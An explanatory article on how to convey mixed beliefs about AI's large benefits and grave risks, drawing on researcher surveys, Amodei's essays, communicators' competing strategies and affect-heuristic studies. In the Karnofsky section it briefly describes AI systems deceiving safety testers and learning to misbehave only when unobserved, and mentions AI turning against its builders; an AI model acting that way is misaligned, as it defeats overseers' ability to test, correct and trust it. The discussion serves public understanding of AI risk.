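# Communicating mixed beliefs about AI's benefits and risks to the public

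## Believing that AI may help greatly and later do great harm

Many of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) hold mixed beliefs about it. They think it may bring large benefits, for instance in medicine and economic growth, and may also do grave or irreversible harm, often at a later date. Such beliefs are hard to convey to the public because a headline, slogan or poll question usually has room for only one verdict, which tends to be that AI is good or that it is bad.

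Psychologists use the word valence for how good or bad something seems overall, on a single scale. A frame is the way a text or question presents its subject. A message has a valence framing when it presents AI mainly as good or mainly as bad and leaves out how, when and under what conditions it might help or harm. Psychologists, communication researchers and pollsters have gathered evidence on whether such messages mislead people and whether fuller ones do better. Some of this evidence is about AI, and much of it is about other subjects.

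This belief combines an estimate of AI's benefits, which may be very large, with a chance of severe harm, which at the extreme means existential risk (human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). A person can raise her estimate of one without lowering her estimate of the other. People also differ on the order of events. Someone may expect decades of better medicine followed by a loss of control over AI systems, while someone else may expect a few dangerous years followed by the gains. The outcome also depends on what people do. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is usually guessing how governments and companies will behave, and would give a different number if they behaved differently.

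### What AI researchers expect

The largest body of evidence that informed people hold such beliefs comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. According to its *FAQ* on methods, the group surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (preprint January 2024, journal publication October 2025), reports the 2023 survey. Its 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

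For one survey question, respondents had to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) through neutral to extremely bad (such as human extinction), so they could give weight to both good and bad outcomes.

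Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, on the scale of extinction. They make up about a third of the whole sample, and summarizing their view as "AI is good" would leave out the risk they saw. Similarly, 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Altogether, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, but this is weaker evidence of mixed beliefs than the 5% figures, because it includes anyone who gave even 1% to each.

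AI Impacts collected answers for a newer round of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Researchers were asked directly for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their mean answer was 18.3% and their median (the middle answer) was 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. For the same question in 2023, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

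The median doubled from 5% to 10% after only a small rise in the share of people answering 10% or more. That share was 47% in 2023, among those who got this question, and 51% in the new round, across three wordings of it. The rise took the share past one half, and because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, the median went straight to 10% instead of to a value in between.

These averages alone would not show that individuals hold mixed beliefs, because a field in which half the members saw no danger and half saw a great deal would produce similar averages. The commentator Hanania reads the December 2024 answers in roughly this way in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* He points out that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. He is right that the spread is wide, but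 it only shows disagreement between researchers. The 2023 question, with its five outcomes, gives evidence that individual researchers' own estimates are divided.

There are good reasons to treat all of these numbers with care. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. The new round had a response rate of about 10%. Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, and 1,580 of those replies entered the analysis after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places from which AI Impacts drew its list. The choice of respondents can greatly affect the results. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a similar question to their audience beforehand, the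 mean answer was 50.5%.

Wording also affects people's answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents in which year high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it would be by a given year. The first wording put even odds 17 years away, and the second put them 34 years away. This is a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign different texts or questions to respondents, so any difference in the answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the wording. The result is also a warning about framing, since these respondents were specialists answering about their own field.

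The survey supports the first two parts of the mixed belief much better than the rest. The question about five outcomes concerns "the long run" and gives no dates, so a net optimist who assigns 10% to extinction may expect it before the benefits, after them or instead of them. Respondents also did not say how much their estimates depended on human choices. In the new round, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, which indirectly suggests that many think choices matter. Respondents disagreed about pace, with 34% saying they would feel most optimistic with faster progress over the next five years, 34% with slower progress and 29% with the current speed.

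### One author, two essays

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has set out this belief at length in two essays, one on AI's benefits and one on its dangers. *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, describes what powerful AI might achieve in the five to ten years after it arrives, covering physical health, mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, he worries about AI systems with hostile aims of their own, individuals who use AI for mass destruction, dictators or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment and concentrated wealth, and the upheaval that very fast change might cause by itself.

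Amodei defines powerful AI in almost the same words in both texts, as a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. The benefits and the dangers come from the same capability, so on his account it would be a mistake to infer from great danger that the benefits must be small, or the reverse. He thinks most people underestimate both the benefits and the dangers.

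In the earlier essay, he also explains that he usually talks about risks because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks are "not predetermined" and people can greatly change their likelihood. In the later one, he calls the odds good if people act decisively and carefully. He expects the danger to come first, which may surprise readers who think of AI risk as distant. He describes it as a rite of passage that humanity is about to enter, with a far better world on the other side. Others with the same hopes and fears expect the benefits first.

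Each essay acknowledges the other half of the belief in its opening pages, so neither is a pure case of valence framing. The split still affected how people described them. Zvi's long blog response, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, introduces the pair as one text on the upsides and one on the dangers. Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the second essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, but the photo caption calls it a 20,000-word warning. Amodei is one person, and he runs a company and has an interest in how the public sees it. His essays help show what the belief involves, but they are not evidence of how common it is.

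### What a single score leaves out

Combining ratings of AI's benefits and risks into a single good-or-bad score can lose information about how much change people expect. Suppose two people rate the benefits and risks separately, each from 0 to 10. A, who expects an upheaval, gives the benefits 9 and the risks 8. B, who expects AI to change little, gives them 2 and 1. A common way to get a single score is to subtract the risk rating from the benefit rating, which puts both A and B at +1, or slightly favourable.

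Psychologists met this problem long before AI. They call it ambivalence when a person holds strong positive and strong negative evaluations of the same thing at once. Priester and Petty (1996) use Hamlet's attitude to suicide as their illustration: on a scale running from bad to good he might well tick "neutral", and the answer would hide most of the conflict in his mind. The remedy is to collect the two ratings separately and then combine them in a way that preserves the conflict. *Ambivalence versus Valence*, a paper on opposing attitudes, cites Thompson, Zanna and Griffin (1995) for such formulas and explains that they generally reward two things, the overall strength of the two ratings and their similarity. Griffin's version, with P for the positive rating and N for the negative one, is

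ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first term is the average of the two ratings. The second is the gap between them, regardless of which is larger, and it is subtracted because a wider gap means less ambivalence. A scores 8.5 − 1 = 7.5, and B scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The highest possible score is 10, for someone who gives both ratings a 10. A pure enthusiast with ratings of 10 and 0 scores −5, and a person with no view either way scores 0. The formula measures the presence of opposing evaluations, which is not quite the same as feeling torn, since A may hold both calmly.

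C gives the same two ratings as A but expects the harm to come first.

| Person | Benefit (P) | Risk (N) | P − N | Ambivalence | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | +1 | 7.5 | benefits, then harm |
| B | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | little of either |
| C | 9 | 8 | +1 | 7.5 | harm, then benefits |

The formula separates A from B but not A from C, because neither rating includes a date. Yet A could reasonably favour using AI widely now while preparing for a later danger, whereas C has a reason to want precautions in place first. The ratings also leave out conditions, so a person who thinks that good regulation would cut the risk from 8 to 3 cannot say so. And a risk rating of 8 may mean either a likely misfortune or an unlikely catastrophe. Grace and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they asked how much concern various dangers deserve. False information ranked highest, with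 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, but the researchers could not tell whether respondents thought it especially disastrous, especially probable or both.

### Three ways in which a valence framing could fail

Calling AI "good" or "bad" does not necessarily mislead anybody. All summaries drop detail, and people may fill in the missing parts sensibly or not need them. Such a framing may also achieve what its author wants, such as winning attention or votes. The concern here is whether it fails to inform people. It could plausibly do so in three ways, each a hypothesis that evidence could support or refute.

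People who hear that AI is dangerous may wrongly conclude that the speaker sees little benefit in it, or that it has little benefit to offer. Amodei complains of a similar misunderstanding in his first essay. He says he is not a pessimist but that people take him for one because he and his company talk so much about risks, though this is only his impression of his audience.

The affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits from one overall feeling about it, could produce the effect. It would help to explain why people who rate a thing as riskier often rate it as less beneficial. This pattern is a negative correlation. A correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together across people, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (they always rise together). In a population made up only of people like A and B, the correlation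 between benefit and risk would be positive, since A is high on both and B is low on both. A negative correlation therefore depends on the population and the subject, and it cannot by itself establish that a message caused anyone to infer anything.

To test this hypothesis, an experimenter has to give some people a text about risks alone, give others no text or a fuller one, and ask all of them about benefits. If readers of the risk text don't give lower estimates of the benefits than the others, that is evidence against the hypothesis. If they do, the experimenter still has to determine whether their inference is false by comparing it with what the text's author believes or with what the evidence supports.

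A message that starts out with benefits, risks, dates and conditions may also lose them as people repeat it, until only a positive or negative tone is left. Something like this happened to the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article critical of the survey, describes the January 2024 headlines as all variations on one theme, a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That theme left out the larger group who thought good outcomes more likely. It also left out the possibility that humanity survives but permanently loses power, which the direct questions about extinction had included.

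One episode cannot show how often this happens or which details people drop first. Researchers can study both with a diffusion chain, an experiment that tracks how a message changes as each participant passes it to the next. The useful comparison is between chains that begin with a full message and chains that begin with only a verdict. If both kinds end with the same message, careful wording has helped at most the first few readers.

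The last hypothesis is that a poll asking whether AI will be good or bad on the whole will put A, B and C in the same column, and so may report a mildly favourable public when some people are indifferent and others deeply ambivalent. *Ambivalence about Social Welfare*, a study of opinion on another subject, argues that survey researchers now accept ambivalence as a normal feature of attitudes, but that their measures do not yet reflect this.

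A small poll of AI researchers suggests how a single question can hide mixed beliefs. The Romanian site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 of them online in October 2026. Asked a general question about AI's long-term effect on humanity, 48.5% expected it to be fairly good or very good. On another question, 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The two shares add up to 112%, so at least about a dozen people must have given both answers. Their expectations resemble C's, with danger soon and a good result later, but the general question alone would have made them look like optimists. The sample is tiny, and calling a risk "somewhat plausible" is a weak claim.

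How serious the problem is among the general public depends on how strongly high perceived risk goes with low perceived benefit, a correlation the affect heuristic would help to explain. If nearly everyone who sees high risk also sees low benefit, the two ratings carry almost the same information, and a single scale loses little except the timing and the conditions. If people like A and C are common, a good-or-bad question misreports a large part of what the public thinks. The polls of 2026 can help settle how common they are.

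## What communicators recommend, and why they disagree

People who try to explain AI to the public or to governments give one another conflicting advice. They disagree about whether explanations should be longer or shorter, and whether to lead with extinction or hardly mention it. Most of this advice is based on experience and argument and has had little testing, but each recommendation implies a claim about how audiences react that researchers can check.

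### Explain how the danger arises

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worries that listeners will take in only half of a warning about AI. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a January 2023 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines someone who wants a friend to care about AI risk. She needs to convince him that AI could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes and that building it in haste could be dangerous. She starts with AI's power, because that is easier to grasp and he won't care about the danger until he believes AI could be that powerful. He takes in only that first point, decides that the right people or country must build powerful AI before anyone else does, and sets out to help them.

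Karnofsky explains the friend's reaction with two frames. Speeding up a well-run AI company looks helpful in the "competition" frame but harmful in the "caution" frame. The competition frame focuses on who builds powerful AI first, so people who use it may want more investment in AI in less authoritarian countries, faster progress at companies with wise leaders, and a hard line towards rival states. In the caution frame, a race could leave everyone worse off, because AI systems might form dangerous goals and defeat humanity, or because people might rush to seize power and lock in their own values. People who use this frame therefore favour trust between the major powers, less money for AI research, and common standards and monitoring.

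Karnofsky sees some truth in both frames but expects people to overrate competition. He is especially worried about governments and national security circles, where he thinks officials focus much more on staying ahead of other countries than on dangers shared by all countries.

He therefore has misgivings about telling people only that AI will be hugely important, perhaps soon, or that it is dangerous without explaining how or while dwelling on the risks that are easiest to understand. "Dangerous" tends to imply "powerful", so a warning can encourage the same race. A vague warning is also easy to abandon. If people know only that AI systems sometimes misbehave, they may decide the problem is solved once developers train the visible misbehaviour away. But the training may have taught the systems to misbehave only when nobody would catch them, and people who knew of that possibility would question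 the apparent improvement more closely.

The messages he does want to spread supply the missing reasons. One is that advanced AI could come into conflict with all humans, including its builders. Another is that tests may make a system look safer than it is, because the system may deceive the testers. A third is that developers should have to demonstrate that a powerful system is safe before they release it. He would also like people to admire research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) and to accept that companies may have to act against their commercial interests. The first message matters most for the race, because a danger to the builders gives them a reason to slow down.

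Benefits hardly appear in this list. Karnofsky mentions them when he suggests describing in realistic detail a world transformed by AI, including its possibilities for utopia and dystopia. He thinks this might make people less eager to rush, though he says he is not at all sure.

His standard for success is that listeners can hold a reasonable position in a detailed argument. He expects this to come more from repeated contact with people who know the speaker than from viral posts. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes using evidence and reasoning to do good, states this preference more generally in its "fidelity model" of spreading ideas. The model favours channels that preserve nuance, such as long conversations, over channels that reach many people without preserving it.

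Karnofsky says he has seen the story of the friend happen in several significant cases, but he gives no examples. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports a public exchange that fits the story in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. An interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Vance was still thinking about the race with China after reading a warning, though nobody can know what he would have said if he had not read it.

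If Karnofsky is right, people who read only that AI is powerful and dangerous would probably support a national AI race more than people who also read why AI might act against its builders. Those who read the reasons would probably also be slower to relax after reassuring news.

### Choose the few words that will survive

Most of the public will never give a stranger enough time for a detailed explanation. Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, tried to put rough numbers on this problem in *You Get About Five Words* (2019). He asks how much detail a group can share if its members have to act together. Two colleagues who talk for three hours every working day exchange 4.3 million words in a year. Ten people might all read the same few books, or about 200,000 words. A hundred people will have read several of the same blog posts, and a thousand will have read one. With many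 thousands, Arnold says, "You have about five words."

Arnold warns at the top of the essay that the numbers are invented or poorly sourced. Readers objected to them anyway. One described a religious community of about two million people who recite a 245-word creed twice a day and meet every week to read from an 80,000-word text, which they finish each year. Another pointed to Walmart, which coordinates 2.2 million people. Arnold accepted that people can absorb a long text if they read it together under social pressure, though he thought they would struggle to change the text later. He guessed that Walmart relies mostly on oral tradition, and recalled that colleagues at a supermarket had taught him the work over several weeks.

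These cases show that the limit depends on more than audience size. Repetition and strong institutions can raise it a lot, but people who write about AI for the general public usually have neither.

Another commenter, Daniel Filan, complained that the numbers are the easiest part of Arnold's essay to remember, since the title contains "about five" but omits the warning not to take it literally. Arnold then offered a firmer basis for the number, the limits of working memory. People can hold roughly three to seven "chunks" in mind at once, where a chunk is a familiar idea that the mind treats as a unit. Filan replied that a chunk can be much bigger than a word, and Arnold conceded that this would allow more than five words.

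A mixed belief such as "Great benefits first, grave danger later" has six words and about four ideas, so it could fit within either version of the limit. There would be no room for the reasons for the danger, its probability, or what people could do about it. The limit therefore explains why messages lose their reasons and conditions better than it explains why they are reduced to "AI is good" or "AI is bad".

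The software engineer Dan Luu's experience in Microsoft's cloud business suggests that even two ideas can be too many. His colleagues considered outages the greatest risk, yet executives talked only about working fast. People told him that if executives had asked for both speed and reliability, staff could have used each goal as an excuse to neglect the other. But Luu's example concerns instructions to employees, who have to divide their time between priorities, whereas members of the public can believe that AI is both promising and dangerous without immediately having to choose between them.

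Arnold advises writing messages that "degrade gracefully", so that they are still useful after most of the text has been lost. The blogger Zvi, commenting on the essay, says he often decides in advance which five or so words he wants readers to remember. For the Covid-19 pandemic, he chose "Outside, social distance, wear mask."

Arnold's view implies that a long, careful message and a short one on the same subject should look much alike after several people have retold them. Researchers can test this with a diffusion chain. If the retold versions are much alike, communicators should put more effort into choosing the short version.

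### State the alarming conclusion plainly

In September 2025, Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title literally. When the writer Yascha Mounk asked on his podcast what the title meant, Soares first repeated the title, replacing "it" with "artificial superintelligence", an AI far more capable than any human.

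On another podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said his claim is about superintelligence that people build soon, with methods like today's and today's poor understanding of how AI systems work. The book's title keeps only the condition that somebody builds it. The word "anyone" also undercuts the competition frame, because if the claim is true, nobody wins the race. The title thus conveys what Karnofsky most wants people to know, that AI could destroy its own builders, but none of the reasoning he wants them to have.

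It also leaves out the benefits. MIRI says in a footnote to its 2024 communications strategy that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic and would waste a great deal of potential, and that humanity should build it once it knows how to do so safely. Soares told Clearer Thinking that current AI systems have many good effects, and that people don't have to give up chatbots entirely. Someone who knew only the book's title would probably not guess that MIRI holds a mixed belief, with a strict condition attached to the largest benefits.

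To deal with the loss of detail, MIRI's strategy proposed a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complexity the book would omit. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the finished supplement as a place to look up questions and objections that the book could not cover adequately. The communications team hopes that people who come across its message on a talk show or on social media will then look for more, but the additional material helps only those who do.

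MIRI argues for bluntness partly because it wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Its staff think the compromises legislators normally make would be too weak to prevent extinction, and they expect strong enough laws only from legislators who truly believe that everyone will die, including their own children. They also argue that other organisations already offer a softer version of the warning, and that audiences have grown numb to careful political language. They accept that some people may stop inviting them, and that they are probably making some mistakes.

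In a recap of 2024, MIRI's communications team reports many false starts in trying to combine an approachable style with blunt honesty. *Communications in Hard Mode*, by a former English teacher on the team, names apathy as the main enemy. If that is right, a frightening message may have an advantage over a long, balanced explanation.

Soares also argues that listeners notice a speaker's attitude, so someone who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone invites others to treat the belief as shameful. He thinks many well-informed people are privately alarmed but speak mildly in public, and that each takes the others' mildness as a sign that open alarm would sound crazy.

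Soares's example on Clearer Thinking is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, who has publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% or more. Soares says that Hinton's personal figure is nearer 50%, and that Hinton lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. An expert who learns that equally informed people have reached very different numbers has a good reason to move towards them, so this adjustment need not be timidity.

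The evidence that bluntness works comes mainly from the book's reception before publication. Soares recalls asking seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one cited a lack of time. He also openly reports that unsolicited emails to famous people brought few replies, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that a blunt book can win over some serious readers, but nobody gave similar people a milder book for comparison. The endorsers also had a whole book of argument to judge, so their praise is weak evidence of how people who see only the title will react.

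Others have adopted the approach. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) describes how the careers organisation's video team made two videos about AI, then realised that it had kept coming close to the extinction argument without stating it. The team built its third video around that argument.

Soares's advice implies that a plain warning of extinction will raise concern and support for strict measures more than a hedged one, without making the speaker less credible. He distinguishes what speakers claim from how they behave, and agrees that apparent arrogance can annoy people. A fair test would therefore vary the strength of the claim and keep the tone the same.

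### Talk about jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, expect most people to dismiss warnings about existential risk. They argue that these warnings have won attention without producing a lasting public movement, and that campaigners should talk about harms close to people's lives. All four authors work in or near advocacy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups of people who might act on AI risk, and the others are at the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe the existential risk is real, but they recommend other subjects to build public pressure for regulation, which they hope will also reduce that risk.

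They give three psychological reasons why talk of extinction might fail. The most direct is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, so they may play down or reject the message. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. A scenario in which AI speeds up its own development can therefore feel unrealistic, even to someone who follows each step. Finally, people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

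Psychologists established these tendencies in studies of other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues infer that they apply to AI. The argument about death fits poorly with some of their own examples. They report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides of young people who had used chatbots. Those stories also reminded people of death, as did *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they say succeeded in moving the public. They explain in a footnote that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If familiarity can make a film about mass death effective, the main obstacle to communicating AI's risks may be that they are far from ordinary experience.

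The authors also wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also scored highly, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth of six.

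This method, maximum difference scaling, ranks messages but does not measure how much each one influences people, so a message that loses most of its comparisons might still influence someone who sees it alone. The test had no control group, and it recorded survey preferences, which may not predict whether people will sign a petition or phone a representative. It also included only three sentences about extinction, a small sample of what a campaigner could say.

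Other results in the same paper complicate the case for emphasizing jobs. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about employment but rarely saw it as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Concern about losing control of AI is also common. The authors cite polls that put it at around 60%, while 57% of people in their own five-country survey were concerned about jobs. But they claim that worries about jobs and children are better at getting people to act.

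Karnofsky and Soares would both object to the plan. Karnofsky fears that people who learn only about the easy risks may relax once someone has dealt with them. Soares thinks listeners can tell when a speaker is asking for less than his beliefs call for. The message also may not serve the goal, since a law that protects children from chatbots or helps workers retrain might do nothing to stop a company from building a dangerous system.

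Campaigners could test this strategy by randomly assigning people to a message about jobs, a message about extinction or no message, and counting how many in each group take action. They would also need to check whether people who act on jobs later support measures against catastrophe, because the strategy depends on that.

### Show people the benefits

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded Google Brain and the online course company Coursera, thinks exaggerated warnings have helped turn the public against AI. He thinks AI developers should win back people's trust by making AI useful to many people and being honest about what it can do. Ng invests in AI companies and teaches AI courses, so he gains from public enthusiasm for AI.

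The five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues use shows the distrust he describes. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI will benefit humanity. Some 42% believed that AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, against 33% who believed they do. Optimism was more common among men and the better-off. The authors suspect that people who are doing well see AI as part of a system that works for them, while others see it as another thing that makes life less secure.

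This is a problem for Ng's approach. Someone may accept that AI will improve medicine and grow the economy, but still expect other people to get the gains. A general promise of benefits would not address that doubt. A shorter wait at her own clinic might impress her more, but communicators can't provide that through messaging.

Amodei usually talks about risks because he assumes that markets will deliver many of the benefits whether or not anyone advertises them. That reasoning also counts against Ng, who would have to reply that a hostile public can delay those benefits.

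If Ng is right, people who see concrete and believable benefits should trust AI and its developers more. Anyone who wants to convey a mixed belief would also need to ask these people about risk. A story about a new medicine gives readers no reason to think that losing control of AI is less likely, so it misleads them if it lowers their estimate of that danger.

### Explain the institutions behind the outcome

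The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how people think about social issues, advises communicators to explain systems and institutions and to avoid stories about heroes and villains. It applied this advice to AI in a 2021 brief on the technology's social implications.

A story about a villain suggests that replacing him would solve the problem. Readers who hear that a reckless billionaire may cause a disaster could conclude that a more responsible one should build the same system. If they instead learn that competition rewards companies for cutting safety tests short, they can see why a new chief executive might change little and a rule for the whole industry might change more.

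Karnofsky's competition frame resembles a hero-and-villain story with countries as the characters, but Karnofsky himself wants people to notice institutions. He points out that an ordinary company has to put its shareholders first, and he is uneasy when people at AI companies treat commercial success and the good of humanity as roughly the same goal.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that films such as *The Terminator* help people to imagine AI getting out of control, but that their charismatic heroes and killer robots make the danger seem fictional. But villains may also help to mobilise people. Many of Trippenbach and colleagues' respondents complained about social media companies and their leaders, and an explanation based on market incentives may not make people as angry.

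A test would support the FrameWorks advice if readers of an institutional explanation were more supportive of rules that bind every developer and less supportive of backing or punishing particular people. The test should also record how many readers finish the explanation.

### Disagreements about aims and about audiences

Some of these communicators disagree because they want different things. Karnofsky wants people to understand the problem, MIRI wants governments to stop the development of frontier AI, Trippenbach and colleagues want political action, and Ng wants trust. A message about jobs could produce more petitions than a long explanation but less understanding. Karnofsky and Trippenbach could then both be right about how to reach their own goals, and no experiment could settle which goal matters more.

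They also disagree about AI itself. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that MIRI's people put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at around 95 to 99%. He describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as expecting an exciting technology with perhaps a 5, 15 or 30% chance of catastrophe. The book's title is a fair summary of what someone at 95% believes. The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey answered 10%, so she could not honestly say that everyone dies, and if she followed Soares's advice to say what she believes, her message would be mixed.

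Alexander also notices that each camp believes its own message is better public relations. Moderates think caution keeps them on good terms with governments, universities and companies. MIRI thinks the public is tired of caution and would respond to a clear case. Alexander thinks both sides sincerely believe their positions and don't want to adjust their messages for publicity. But MIRI writes in its strategy that it chose its blunt style partly because it expects bluntness to work best. Both camps' beliefs about what works deserve suspicion, because people may find it easy to believe that audiences want to hear what they already want to say.

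Soares and Trippenbach both want strong measures against catastrophic risk, but they predict opposite reactions to talk of extinction. Soares draws on private meetings with officials and on readers who agreed to look at a book, while Trippenbach draws on a survey whose respondents compared single sentences online. Each could be right about the audience he knows. They disagree most sharply about the general public, which MIRI also hopes to persuade.

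Political events rarely settle such arguments. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had urged its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one drafter, a friend of his, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have passed. Soares concluded that the warning had been too weak. He pointed to politicians who opposed AI regulation because it would help China or protect established companies, which suggested to him that they had never understood the bill as a response to an extinction threat. Soares admits that the events fit both views.

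*You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can reliably predict how their own words will shift the range of opinions considered acceptable in public debate (the Overton window), because the result depends on intermediaries, media distortion and opponents' reactions. It therefore recommends communicating simply rather than strategically. This argument counts equally against softening a warning to keep the debate open and sharpening one to widen the range of acceptable opinion.

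The effect of a message on individual readers is much easier to measure, and two of the predictions about it point in opposite directions. According to the affect heuristic, people who read that AI is dangerous will tend to think it less beneficial. Karnofsky fears that the same readers will see AI as a prize that their side must win. Both effects could occur in one person, who might expect less good from AI in their own life and still want their country to have it first. An experiment that asked only how beneficial AI is could miss this, because the person might be thinking of the benefit to society or of the advantage to whoever has AI first.

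## Experiments on how people judge risk and benefit together

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people who think a technology is dangerous also think it is less useful. Most of this research is on technologies other than AI. People tend to see cigarettes and food additives as very risky and not very beneficial, and vaccines and antibiotics as the reverse.

This inverse correlation is puzzling because risk and benefit are different things. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, use roller blades as an example. The benefit is an entertaining pastime and the risk is an injury from a collision with a car, and knowing the size of one is little help in estimating the other. They also argue that risk and benefit should tend to rise together across the technologies a society uses, because very useful technologies may be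 safe or dangerous, but governments usually ban things that are both useless and dangerous. They infer this rather than measure it, and cigarettes are an obvious exception. But even if risk and benefit were unrelated in the world, an inverse correlation in people's ratings would need an explanation.

### Dread and the unknown

This research began with the regulatory question of how much risk people will accept in exchange for a benefit. Chauncey Starr had proposed inferring the answer from economic data. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) instead asked people directly. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power.

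Participants also rated each item on nine scales, such as whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and how well science understands it. The answers fell into two dimensions, dread risk and unknown risk. People fear dread risks on a gut level and expect them to be catastrophic and fatal. Unknown risks are new, delayed and involuntary, and neither scientists nor the people exposed to them fully understand them. Later studies, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), found similar groupings, with lack of control also part of dread. The two dimensions help explain why nuclear power often feels more dangerous than driving, although car crashes kill and injure far more people each year.

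Neither dimension explains why perceived benefit would fall as perceived risk rises. *How safe is safe enough?* reports little systematic relationship between the two, although Finucane and colleagues cite it as evidence that the relationship is inverse. Participants also said how much safer each item would have to be for its risk to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be while still being acceptable. They were willing to tolerate more risk from items they considered more beneficial.

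Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with 83 Americans, using the same 30 items and nearly the same instructions (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). They again found two dimensions, and the ranking of the risks had barely changed in almost 40 years. The participants' average ratings of benefit and risk were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of about +0.06 across the 30 items. Smoking and handguns scored high on risk and low on benefit, but nuclear power, firefighting and police work scored high on both, and food colouring scored low on both.

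The instructions may explain why participants kept their judgments of risk and benefit apart. Some participants rated only benefits, and the researchers told them to ignore risks, such as the fact that swimmers sometimes drown. The others rated only the risk of dying and had to ignore benefits. Neither group was to subtract anything from its ratings. People seem able to separate the two judgments when they get such careful instructions, but polls and newspaper articles rarely provide them.

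### One feeling behind two ratings

The inverse correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit appears readily when the questions are looser. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found it with two different measures and traced it to people's overall evaluation of each activity or technology. People who liked something tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and those who disliked it did the opposite.

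Finucane and colleagues, including Alhakami and Slovic, attributed this to the affect heuristic. They use "affect" to mean a feeling such as happiness or sadness, or the sense that something is good or bad. They argue that people judging a risk find it easier to consult this feeling than to weigh the pros and cons or recall examples. People also use the same feeling to judge benefit, so someone who dislikes nuclear power will rate its risk high and its benefit low without having considered either very closely.

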